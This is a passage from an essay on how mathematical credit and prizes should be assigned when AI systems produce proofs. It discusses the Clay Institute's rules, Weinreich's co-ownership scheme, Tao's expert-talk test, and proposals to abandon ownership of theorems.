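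The institute has awarded only one of the prizes, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman turned it down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, who had developed the main method, deserved at least as much credit. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are in a similar position to Hamilton, and the rule about earlier insights seems to fit them well. OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, but the institute can consider the question without a claim, since Perelman hadn't asked for his prize either.

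The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on September 11, reported that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute hoped for "waves of new human understanding" but did not make them a condition. On December 4, after the Riemann proof, it wrote about the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that it had made its rules when computers were much less useful for checking proofs, but said that the principles behind them, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid.

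If we take that phrase literally, a proof that every number theorist trusts because Lean checked it still doesn't qualify, since the acceptance has to come from understanding. The institute therefore requires both proof and understanding, at least for its prize. This is sensible, since one of its stated purposes in offering the prizes is to encourage people to work on deep problems.

The institute's rules seem to leave open who should receive the prize money. In earlier cases, the person who found a proof was usually the first to understand it. Suppose that a group of number theorists publishes the first full human account of the Riemann proof in 2029. Because they supplied the understanding, the institute might credit them with the solution and treat Alpöge's file as an earlier insight on which it depends. It could also decide that Alpöge solved the problem and the others explained his solution,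 or possibly divide the prize between them.

### Weinreich's co-owners

Weinreich would replace authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who shows the command of a proof that we expect of an author could become a co-owner, even years after publication. Some papers would have a few owners and others hundreds. Journals would decide what counts as showing command and keep the list of owners. He rejects both papers with thousands of coauthors and an invented collective author such as Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, because he thinks neither suits a world where people can become authors without understanding the work or taking responsibility for it.

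Under this scheme, the Riemann proof would have had no owners on the day of its release, which would have been accurate because nobody understood it yet. It would also reward people who learn the proof thoroughly, which is work that mathematics badly needs.

But the list of owners would be a poor record of who found the proof. A student who masters it in 2035 would have the same status as Alpöge, while Stepanov would have none, even though the proof might not exist without his method. Journals could solve this by keeping a history of the discovery next to the list of owners.

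The time required is a harder problem, and Weinreich admits that the scheme would take "immense amounts" of it. If each examination took two examiners 40 hours each, examining one owner for each of the 350 or so results in OpenAI's October release would take 28,000 hours of examiners' time, or about 14 years of full-time work. It is also unclear who would examine the first candidate for the Riemann proof, since nobody else would yet understand it. Examiners could use the Lean file to check the candidate's answers, but they would still have to think of the right questions.

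### Tao's expert talk as a test of credit

Tao's rule that authors must be able to give experts a clear and correct talk also requires the talk to be properly attributed. If OpenAI had applied this test before September 8, somebody would have had to explain to specialists in fluid dynamics where the layers came from, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's names would almost certainly have come up. By Bubeck's own account, his team lacked research-level expertise in the subject, so it would probably have needed outside help to give the talk.

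Alpöge could probably have met the attribution condition in November, because his note and timeline explain where the main ideas came from, even though he couldn't yet explain the whole proof. But Tao's rule is a test of whether to publish, not of who the authors are. Nobody thinks Jack Thorne's talk on the Riemann proof made him its author. Under Weinreich's scheme, enough such talks, with enough hard questions, might make him a co-owner.

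Tao also wants mathematicians to attach less importance to being first to solve a problem and more to explaining, refereeing and organizing proofs. This would help the people now working through the Riemann proof. It might also reduce the damage from races like the one over Navier–Stokes, since the losing team could still earn a lot of credit by explaining the result.

### Giving up ownership

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch consider a more radical response, which is to end ownership culture and stop treating theorems as anybody's property. The Riemann proof is already a little like something nobody owns, since other people soon shortened it and extended its method. Open-source software works in much the same way. Anybody can change a program, and a public log records each change, so contributors keep their credit although nobody controls the result.

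If being first brought no reward, mathematicians would have less reason to hide promising ideas, which Tao fears they will start doing. But they would still need some way to decide whom to hire. Zelmanov points out that young mathematicians have traditionally made their names by solving problems of moderate difficulty, which AI can now solve at the press of a button. If nobody owned results, hiring committees would have to judge candidates another way, perhaps by questioning them in person about work they say they understand.

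AI companies would also have to give up ownership of results. They want to be first because proving a famous theorem is good advertising, and they would still want this if mathematicians stopped caring about priority. If mathematicians alone gave up ownership, people like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would lose their claim to recognition, while the company that took the last step would still get the headlines.
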